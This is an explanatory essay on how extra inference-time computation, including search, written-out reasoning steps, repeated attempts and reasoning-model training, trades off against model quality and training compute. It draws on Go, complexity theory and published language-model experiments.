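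The table gives a rough idea of how far this can go. AlphaGo Zero's bare network, with one pass per move, came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 with a search spread over 176 chips. AlphaGo Fan was not an earlier version in the same training run, and it had learned partly from human games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. More recently, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from a chess network that had earlier been rated 2,374, give or take 37 points, when it chose every move in a single pass without search. That rating comes from games between chess programs, so it can't be compared with a human player's.

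The loop's improvement slowed over time. Neumann and Gros note that the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails with little improvement. If the trend they found in simpler games holds for Go, much larger networks would have played better after the same training time. A forecaster would need to know how much each round improves the network, how long each round takes and when the improvement levels off, none of which can be inferred from how much one version gains by searching longer.

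GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* draws a similar distinction for language models. A company can spend more computation on answering a user's request or on producing better answers to train a model on. AI companies now use the second approach to train reasoning models, but it is harder to apply to most of their work than to Go.

### From board games to language models

Go has exact rules, so a program can predict the position after any move perfectly, with very little computation. Every finished game has a clear winner, and this result can be used to correct the network even when its search was wrong. Self-play also provides an opponent that improves at the same rate as the program. A scientist planning an experiment has none of these advantages. The experiment may be affected by something the plan left out, a test may take months, and experts may disagree about whether the result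 was good.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that the search space is far more constrained in games than in open-ended text, which can continue in an enormous number of ways. Researchers can train a second model to judge partial answers, much as AlphaGo's value network judged positions, but these judges are expensive and often overfit, meaning that they learn peculiarities of their training examples. For many earlier uses of language models, checking an answer was also about as hard as writing it.

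Villalobos and Atkinson nevertheless expected a similar trade-off between training and inference in most language tasks. They considered several techniques besides tree search and estimated that 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could make up for about 10 times less training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses their work and Jones's to suggest that ten times more inference-time compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the initial phase when a model learns from large amounts of text. Jones's results for Hex imply that ten times more inference-time compute helps as much as about seven times more training compute.

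*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is close to Jones's 15.

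The match may be a coincidence. The figures come from the best models in each group, but different companies released these models at different times, and the training compute for many of them is an estimate. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. If the models with less training were a third of the size of the others, 14 times as many tokens would take less than five times as much computation. However, the language models also resembled the Hex agents in that their scores levelled off as they used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

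A controlled experiment would use models trained for the purpose, as Jones's did. Roberts, Cho and colleagues came closer to this in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), with 106 small language models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They asked how to divide a given amount of computation among a model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the number of attempts it makes at each question. One attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as 70 attempts by a one-billion-parameter model. Their best designs were much smaller than usually recommended and were trained on much more text.

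That result concerns how to allocate training compute as much as how to replace it. It also depends on a generous scoring rule that counts a model as successful if any of its attempts is correct. In Go, the rules determine the winner, but someone who asks a language model a question usually has to decide which answer to trust. The tasks were simple, such as basic arithmetic and short factual questions, because such small models could not do much else.

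*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a system generates several candidate answers and a scoring rule selects one. Generating more candidates was a better use of computation than extra training when the scoring rule was good and the task was easy enough. This advantage shrank as the task became harder.

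## A transformer with and without written-out steps

More search made the Hex programs better at a game they could already play. For a language model, more time to write out its reasoning may also change which problems it can solve. In 2023 and 2024, several groups of theorists proved that writing intermediate steps lets a network of fixed size solve kinds of problems that, under widely held assumptions, it could not solve in general by answering immediately.

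### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer updates all the lists at the same time. It does this mainly through attention, which adds information to each token's list from the other tokens most relevant to it. In a model that generates text, this information can come only from earlier tokens.

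Within a layer, no position has to wait for another, so transformers run well on chips that do thousands of operations at once. Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and carried a running state forward, which made them slow to train. But the transformer has a limit, which Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers who test language models. The number of layers is fixed, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens passes through as many layers as a prompt of ten. The network does far more arithmetic in parallel on the longer prompt, but it has no more layers in which to build one result on another.

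Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that each take in some bits and output one. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that circuits match transformers better than the grammars and automata linguists use, because a transformer, like a circuit, works in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds roughly to total computation. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds roughly to the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

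Three classes of problem matter most here. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³, say, but not as 2^n). The gates can take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Because the depth is constant, gates working in parallel finish in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. Adding up a long column of numbers is in TC0. In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of rounds. P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, with no separate limit on depth.

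TC0 lies inside NC1, which lies inside P. Most complexity theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved even that TC0 differs from P. Most claims about what a transformer can't do in one pass depend on this belief.

### Shuffling five cups

Five cups labelled A to E sit in a row, and a long list of shuffles rearranges them. If the first shuffle swaps the first two cups and the second moves the last cup to the front, the row becomes BACDE and then EBACD. In the opposite order, the same two shuffles give AEBCD. Because the order matters, counting how often each shuffle appears isn't enough to work out the final row. Adding up a long list of numbers and finding the remainder after dividing by seven is easier, because the numbers can be added in any order.

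The cups are also easy for anyone who writes down the row after each shuffle. There are only 120 possible rows, and each step needs only the current row and the next shuffle. A transformer with a chain of thought can work the same way. At each step, it reads the last row it wrote, uses attention to find the next shuffle, and writes the new row. A list of 1,000 shuffles takes 1,000 steps, and no step is harder than the first.

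To answer in one pass, the network needs a shortcut. Any two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so it could combine neighbours in pairs, halving the list each round. A list of 1,000 shuffles would take ten rounds, and a million would take 20. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which puts the problem in NC1. In 1986 David Barrington proved that a constant-depth solution to this problem would yield one for every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a network with a fixed number of layers must fail once the list is long enough. With four cups or fewer, constant depth is enough.

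Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Only the networks that wrote out each intermediate result solved it well. The others mostly stayed near 20 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing a number from one to five. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the networks more to learn from, the researchers also trained networks to predict the same intermediate results without letting them read their own predictions back. These networks also failed, which suggests that the benefit came from reading the results back.

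The example applies less to large models than to small ones. A network that did one round of pairing in each layer would need only 20 layers for a million shuffles, and many models have more than that. The theorem concerns lists that grow without limit, so it does not rule out a large model handling every list that fits in its prompt. However, the model might not learn the pairing trick in training.

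### How much each extra step adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of steps it can write before answering. The table gives the main results and the number of steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| Steps allowed | For 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can compute |
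|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little more, if anything |
| Linear | 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cups |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Polynomial | 1,000 to some fixed power | Exactly the problems in P |

The result for transformers without written-out steps comes from earlier work by the same two researchers. It assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to keep track of positions (about 20 bits for a million tokens). Li and colleagues studied networks whose precision stays fixed and which round after every addition, as real hardware does. They found an even lower limit, a class called AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't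 tell whether a long string of bits contains an even number of ones.

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. If each step writes one bit, T steps have 2^T possible chains. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about ten steps and 1,024 chains. A circuit can check that many in parallel and keep the one in which each step follows from the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal allow for a slightly larger gain under their own assumptions, but they could not name a reasoning problem that such a short chain would help solve.

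With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, one machine step per token. The network has nowhere to store the machine's tape, so it writes down each change to the tape. To read a cell, it uses attention to find the most recent change to that cell. Li and colleagues use a similar construction for circuits, where each token gives the output of one gate. The written-out computation can therefore be much deeper than the network.

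In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show the same effect for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a network with a fixed number of layers can give the answers directly only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. But a network of constant size can write out the full solution, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. It can do this because writing out the solution breaks the problem into steps that a small network can manage.

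The positive results use slightly idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and they change how each layer rescales its inputs. Such choices may matter less than they seem to, since *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a related kind of transformer, numerical precision and depth were the main factors and many other design choices made no difference.

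### Many passes at once

Parallel passes add computation without adding dependent steps. One way to provide these passes is to append blank tokens to the prompt, which gives the network more positions to work on but no results to read back. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with polynomially many blanks can solve every problem in TC0 and none outside it. Li and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a language model did no better when it wrote a row of dots in place of its working than when it answered directly.

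The steps don't have to be in words. A network that also has blank tokens can solve the cup problem and many others outside TC0 by repeating a block of its layers, with the number of repetitions growing with the logarithm of the input's length. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results in which such repetition matches or exceeds a written chain with the same number of rounds. The gain in these cases comes from added depth, which writing out steps can also provide.

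Independent attempts can replace a long chain of steps only by guessing the chain. If each step is one bit, 20 steps have about a million possible chains, which a large data centre could try at once, but 100 steps have about 10^30, which is too many for any data centre.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that this limit affects many practical problems. In their Sudoku example, several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra people have to wait. Extra people speed up only the easy puzzles, even though many easy puzzles might take as much total work as one hard one. They hypothesize that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, planning and physical simulation, requires more steps that depend on earlier ones, not just more parallel computation.

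They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it in a depth that grows only as some power of the logarithm of n. By this definition the cup problem is parallel, because pairing solves it in few enough rounds, although Li and colleagues had called it inherently serial. A better example of a serial problem is Rule 110, which produces each new row of black and white cells from the previous row using eight simple rules. Nobody knows a general way to compute a distant row while skipping most of the work in between. A fast parallel method for Rule 110 could be adapted to every problem in P, which most theorists think is impossible.

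Taking many steps in order doesn't guarantee more depth either. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start with random noise and refine it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues prove that if the refining network is limited to TC0, the whole process can reliably solve only TC0 problems, even with infinitely many rounds. The theorem assumes a well-trained network and an answer of fixed size. This result fits the observation that diffusion models for text perform about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

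Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the general case. Most instances of a serial problem may have shortcuts, and a good approximation may be enough. Their extension of the argument to mathematics questions is less convincing. They point out that such questions form chains of dependent calculations, but a typical school problem needs only a few calculations, and a theorem about chains of unlimited length has little bearing on such short ones.

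Experiments on language models give mixed results on whether one long chain of reasoning works better than several shorter attempts. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, identify problems about connections in a graph for which matching one long chain takes exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that, on a task requiring many steps in order, a majority vote among direct answers helped only slightly, even when the votes used as many tokens as a chain of thought. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that on mathematics tests with a budget of 16,000 tokens, several separate chains were about 22 per cent more accurate than one chain that the researchers had prolonged by telling the model to keep thinking. Each separate chain was also serial, so the experiment compared a few moderately deep attempts with one very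 deep attempt.

The theory strengthens Bostrom's view that speed superintelligence suits long series of steps better than collective superintelligence does. A mind that runs a thousand times faster can solve an inherently serial problem in as little as a thousandth of the time. A thousand ordinary minds may be hardly faster than one, because no practical amount of parallel computation can replace the serial steps.

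### What counts as the mind?

The network can follow a long list of shuffles only when it writes out its steps. This can look as if extra time has turned a worse mind into a better one, if quality means being able to do tasks that were previously out of reach in practice.

But a single pass may be the wrong thing to compare with a mind. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which each result affects what to do next and when to stop. A single pass can carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but it can't keep selecting new ones for as long as the problem requires. Allowing a fixed number of written steps, such as five, doesn't solve this, because harder problems need more. Liu and colleagues distinguish an architecture from a model, which also includes the procedure for running it. By that definition, a transformer that answers in one pass and one that writes a chain of thought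 are different models, even with the same parameters.

People also do badly if they have to answer after a glance. We wouldn't say that letting them follow the cups one shuffle at a time makes them a different kind of thinker. Bostrom's sped-up human already has a brain that can build one thought on another, so the theorems don't describe what such a mind gains from running faster. On the accuracy curves above, letting a network read its own results raises its ceiling on some tasks. Giving it more steps after that is closer to moving along the new curve.

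### Able to compute, able to learn

The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, a limit Merrill and Sabharwal state explicitly. It is especially clear in Li and colleagues' construction, which stores a gate-by-gate description of the circuit in the network's parameters and uses a different network for each input length, so whoever builds the network must already know how to solve the problem.

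The universality objection has the same gap, because a transformer could in principle run any program included in its prompt, but someone would still have to supply a good one. The theorems also imply that every such network, large or small, can eventually compute the same things. They therefore can't explain why one language model reasons better than another with the same number of steps, a difference that must come from what the models have learned.

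Feng and colleagues provide some evidence that networks can learn to use written steps. They trained small transformers on a million examples of each of four tasks, including arithmetic and linear equations. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions were almost perfect, even when a solution was about 500 tokens long. Networks with three to five layers trained only on the answers mostly scored below 60 per cent. A network trained on worked solutions for expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, so it had not just memorised its examples.

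However, the worked solutions gave these networks the method, so the experiment did not test whether they could have invented it. The researchers leave open how a model could learn such methods from few worked solutions or from answers alone. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this by letting reasoning models learn from their own successful attempts, but the theorems don't predict how often this will produce a good method.

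### The limits of polynomial time

Even a network that had learned the best possible method would face limits. Theorists have proved that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes exponential time, so no chain of polynomial length is enough. The same is true of many scheduling and planning problems unless P equals NP, which most theorists doubt. Liu and colleagues note that the main obstacle in such problems is the total amount of computation, not the number of dependent steps.

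Polynomial time can also be far too long. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. Suppose a model reads a problem of 10,000 tokens and writes 100 tokens a second. A chain as long as the square of the input length would take about 12 days, and one as long as the cube would take more than 300 years. At 100 times that speed, the chains would take under three hours and about three years. Running more copies of the model would not shorten either chain. A forecaster would therefore need to know how fast a model can write as well as how many copies its owners can run.

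## A weaker language model given many attempts

Extra copies of a model can still help if each one attempts the whole problem. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a hundred attempts may well include a correct one. A weak model with many attempts might therefore do as well as a better model with one, depending on how likely each attempt is to succeed and whether anyone can tell which attempt succeeded.

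### The arithmetic of coverage

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers also call it pass@k. Suppose that a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and that no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

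1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1 per cent and k is 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If p is one in a million, the chance after 100 attempts is only about 0.01 per cent. Reaching an even chance of success takes about 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 in the first case and about 693,000 in the second. The small reasoning model in the invented example took 20 seconds per answer, so it would need about 160 days to make 693,000 attempts one after another.

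Such tiny probabilities arise easily. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right one time in four will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. A model that gets each step right 63 per cent of the time will solve it about once in a hundred. The better model is two and a half times as likely to get each step right, but the weaker one needs 10,000 times as many attempts to match it. If something could check each step separately, the weaker model would need only about four tries per step, or 40 in all. This helps explain why Bostrom expected quality to matter most for problems with no intermediate steps that could be checked.

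With unlimited attempts, the difference between the models disappears. As Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys*, any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will eventually reach perfect coverage. So will a machine that picks tokens at random, although with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would write a particular 100-token answer only about once in 10^470 attempts. The claim that all minds can eventually solve the same problems is therefore true here only in a sense that also applies to the random machine.

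### Why the curve for a whole test is smooth

Coverage of a single problem rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. The model almost always fails with far fewer attempts and almost always succeeds with far more. The problems on a test vary widely in difficulty, so their coverage rises at different numbers of attempts. The table shows an invented test with four problems.

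| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

After the first ten attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 24 points to the average. The rise stays steady only if there are always unsolved problems that the model would probably solve with ten times as many attempts. If the remaining problems all had a p of one in a million, the curve would stay nearly flat over many more attempts.

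The average success rate also predicts the curve poorly. In this example the average is 2.8 per cent, and putting it into the formula would predict 94 per cent coverage after 100 attempts instead of 43 per cent. Roberts and colleagues avoid this error by letting p vary between questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between zero and one.

### What extra attempts achieved in 2024

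Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. For four of them, they generated 10,000 attempts per problem with each of two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, asks models to fix real software faults. For this set, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 attempts per fault. It fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 per cent.

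Several attempts by a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt by a stronger model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24 per cent for $39, and one by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 per cent for $51. When two Llama models were given equal computation, the better size depended on the problems. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the larger Llama on two sets of mathematics word problems, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

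Within a family of models, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts had similar shapes, but the weaker models' curves lay further to the right. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of a better model's attempts to reach the same coverage. Jones measured a similar exchange rate in Hex, but this one holds only where the curves keep the same shape.

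Repeated attempts did not help Pythia, a family of older open models, on CodeContests. Its eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. An experiment of this size can't distinguish a zero chance of success per attempt from a chance of one in a million, but the difference wouldn't matter to anyone paying for the attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated attempts raised the coverage of a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters from 0.27 per cent to 57 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from lucky guesses, since many of the answers are short numbers and only the final answer counted.

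*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a model given extra attempts with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Both had the same total computation for training and answering. The smaller model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, which the researchers trained either to revise its own answers or to score the steps of a solution. They tested both models on 500 MATH questions.

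Within this total, the smaller model has room for more extra attempts than the factor of 14 alone would allow, because it also takes less computation to train. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while answering takes about two. If the larger model would write as many tokens over its lifetime as it read in training, the smaller model can use about 53 times the computation of a single attempt on each answer. If the larger model would write ten times as many tokens as it read, the figure falls to about 18.

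Snell and colleagues found that a smaller model with extra computation often did better than a larger model on easy and intermediate questions. On harder questions, it did better only when the models would write few tokens compared with the number they were trained on. On the hardest fifth of questions, extra attempts helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of computation.

They had sorted the questions by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts, so the hardest fifth were by definition those with the smallest p. The formula need not, in principle, apply to beam search, one of their methods, because it checks steps along the way. It generates several possible next steps, keeps those that score best, and continues from them. On moderately hard questions, beam search did better than choosing among complete answers. On the hardest fifth, neither method made much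 progress, even with 256 attempts.

Later experiments showed that extra attempts could make up for a larger difference in size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH questions. This result required a method suited to the smaller model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the questions. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared common methods on eight open models and found that none was best in every case.

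### More reliable, or able to solve more?

A larger model can score higher than a smaller one because it solves the same problems more often, or because it solves problems that the smaller one almost never solves. Extra attempts can make up for only the first advantage. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) distinguishes these two advantages on four sets of programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

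On three of the sets, the largest model's single-attempt score was 8 to 16 points higher than the smallest model's. But the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts varied by less than 3 points across the family, so the larger models were mainly more reliable. On the fourth set, LiveCodeBench, that share varied by 13 points, and the 7-billion-parameter model still failed to solve 57 per cent of tasks in 500 attempts.

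Eight attempts by that 7-billion-parameter model beat one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four sets and virtually tied it on the other. The eight attempts took less time and about a quarter of the memory. However, the system used some of each task's tests to choose which of the eight programs to submit.

### Finding the correct answer

Without such tests, coverage can rise while the submitted answers hardly improve. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the smaller Llama's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing one answer: a majority vote, a reward model that scored each solution, and a vote weighted by those scores. The method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent correct. The model had produced the right answer to almost every question among its 10,000 attempts, but more than half of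 the answers these methods selected were wrong.

Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose that 30 per cent of attempts give the right answer, 40 per cent give the same wrong one, and the rest are scattered. A single attempt is right 30 per cent of the time, but as the number of attempts grows, the vote becomes almost certain to choose the wrong answer.

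Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) observed such questions in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*. They tested four models on seven sets of questions with three ways of selecting an answer, for 84 combinations, and allowed up to 128 attempts per question. In 79 combinations, the average question needed fewer attempts than the number that gave the best score for the whole set, and in 78 of those it needed less than half as many. The models kept doing better on a minority of questions as attempts increased, which raised the best number for the whole set. The calculation counts a question that the model never gets right as needing only one attempt, so some of the excess attempts went to questions that no number of attempts would have solved.

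The waste is partly avoidable. Wang and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate, from the model's internal activity before it began to answer, how many attempts a question needed. This more than halved the time and memory used, with little change in accuracy. Snell and colleagues also adjusted their method to the difficulty of each question, and in the best case matched ordinary repeated attempts with about a quarter of the computation. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each question and did not count the computation those attempts used.

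### Proofs, tests and judgement

Reliably picking out correct attempts requires a verifier, which is anything that can tell them from wrong ones. Even a small error rate matters when correct attempts are rare. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are correct when 1 per cent of attempts are correct, but only about one in 10,000 is correct when one attempt in a million is. More attempts don't raise this share, because they add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. The verifier therefore has to be more accurate when the problem is harder for the model.

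Proof checkers come closest to this standard. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so people can trust an accepted proof even if the model failed a million times first. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Many mathematical questions have no formal version, although Brown and colleagues suggest translating them for a proof checker.

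Software tests are less reliable because they run a program on only some of its possible inputs. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they checked, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

A model can write its own tests, but these may miss the same cases that its programs get wrong. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, Galanti and colleagues gave a compressed 7-billion-parameter model 50 attempts at each task. It scored 67.9 per cent when some of the official tests guided the choice among them, but 53.5 per cent with tests it had written itself. Many correct and incorrect programs had identical results on its own tests, so no rule based on those results could separate them.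 On two other sets of tasks, having a 32-billion-parameter model write the tests changed the score by about one point or less.

For essays, business strategies or research plans, there is usually no test to run. Brown and colleagues note that creative writing calls for a more subjective comparison, and Galanti and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks with executable tests. Even if one of the hacks in Bostrom's office eventually produced *In Search of Lost Time*, someone would have to recognise it among the other manuscripts. People can often recognise good work without being able to produce it, so extra attempts may still help, but how much they help depends on the quality of the judge.

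### Eight quick attempts or one long one

Galanti and colleagues also compared many short attempts with one long chain of thought. They used two variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same architecture and size, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. In both cases, they used the available tests to guide the choice of answer. The times are for a batch of 40 tasks run together.

| Attempts per task | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
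|---|---|---|---|
| 1 direct | 77.9%, 17 s | 87.9%, 53 s | 43.8%, 115 s |
| 8 direct | 79.3%, 53 s | 89.9%, 137 s | 53.0%, 199 s |
| 50 direct | 79.6%, 130 s | 90.2%, 258 s | 52.6%, 468 s |
| 1 with reasoning | 79.5%, 124 s | 91.2%, 84 s | 51.7%, 186 s |
| 8 with reasoning | 80.9%, 218 s | 92.9%, 193 s | 62.2%, 578 s |

Eight direct attempts came within two points of one reasoned attempt on every benchmark. They were much faster on MBPP+, slower on HumanEval+ and about as fast on LiveCodeBench. At this scale, parallel attempts were a reasonable substitute for a longer chain of thought.

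The reasoning variant did better when given more time. Going from 8 to 50 direct attempts added almost nothing, whereas going from one to eight reasoned attempts added more than ten points on LiveCodeBench. With 50 attempts each, the reasoning variant beat the direct one there by 12 points, although the two had similar coverage, about 68 and 65 per cent by the paper's figures. Most of the difference came from selection using the tests, which found the reasoning variant's correct programs much more often. This may be because more of the direct variant's wrong programs passed the visible tests.

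The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking, because the two variants were also trained differently. There is a separate dispute about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably.

### Training a model for many attempts

If a company knows in advance that it will use many attempts, it can train a different model. Roberts and colleagues recommended small models trained on more text than the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter.

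One test allowed two billion operations for each token of an answer, shared among all the attempts. That allowed about 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters, or two by a model with 455 million. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the smaller model covered 49.9 per cent of questions. The larger model, the best of those trained by the usual recipe, covered 27.3 per cent. Small models trained on extra text did best on all eight tasks tested. Further training on particular tasks reduced the advantage of the extra text but did not remove it.

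How a company plans to use a model can therefore affect how good each attempt should be. But these figures measure coverage. Without a verifier that can reliably pick out the correct attempt, a company that followed the advice could get a model that often generates the right answer but rarely submits it.

### One fast mind or many slow ones?

Repeated attempts can produce a better result without a faster model. A machine that makes a hundred attempts while a person makes one has exactly the same coverage as a hundred copies running at ordinary speed and making one attempt each. But those copies could not replace a faster model on a long chain of thought.

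Repeated attempts therefore fit Bostrom's collective form better than his speed form, especially since modern chips can run them in parallel. When a model answers one question at a time, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same parameters for several attempts. In Galanti and colleagues' tests on MBPP+, the 7-billion-parameter model took only 1.73 times as long to make eight attempts as to make one.

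The copies are a very limited collective, however. Bostrom's scientists can divide up a problem, share results and criticise one another, while these copies work alone on the same task until a verifier picks an answer. Because all ten thousand copies of Pythia have the same training, they also tend to have the same gaps, so they are no substitute for ten thousand people who have learned different things. Galanti and colleagues suggest letting parallel attempts communicate and refine one another's work, which would make the copies more like a team.

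A sped-up human would also have the advantage of remembering failed attempts and trying something else, so p would change from one attempt to the next. The formula doesn't account for this. Snell and colleagues' revision method does a little of this by showing the model up to four of its earlier answers. It slightly outperformed the same number of independent attempts. Easy questions benefited most from a single series of revisions, while harder ones did best with several series in parallel. But the model also turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones when it revised them.

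The failures on the hardest questions are therefore weak evidence about speed superintelligence. They show that a model with a tiny chance of success gains little from starting over many times. A mind that used the same time to build on its own work might do better.

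## A reasoning model given more time to think

A reasoning model can read its own failed attempts within one long chain of thought and try something different. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. The company reported that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose with more training and with more computation per answer, but it published little about how it trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming, and published the model's parameters and an account of its training. Much of the public research on thinking time uses R1 or smaller open models like it.

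### How training produces longer reasoning

The training needs problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with tests. As Yue, Chen and colleagues explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the model writes a solution, and a checking program returns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward.

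DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, which generates a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 8 of 32 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 32 attempts are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

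Attempts in which the model checks its work or abandons a failing approach reach the right answer more often. Training therefore makes these steps more common and the chains of thought longer, even though the reward doesn't depend directly on whether the model takes such steps. DeepSeek showed this with R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. With one attempt per problem, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training, while its typical chain of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

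Base models sometimes do some of this already. Yue and colleagues generated 2,048 solutions to each of the hardest AIME questions with a base model, and the correct ones they picked out tended to be long and to reflect on earlier steps. Some of the added length may serve no purpose. Agarwal and colleagues note that GRPO's penalty for mistakes varies with solution length, which can affect length whether or not the extra text helps.

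### Equal gains at multiplying cost

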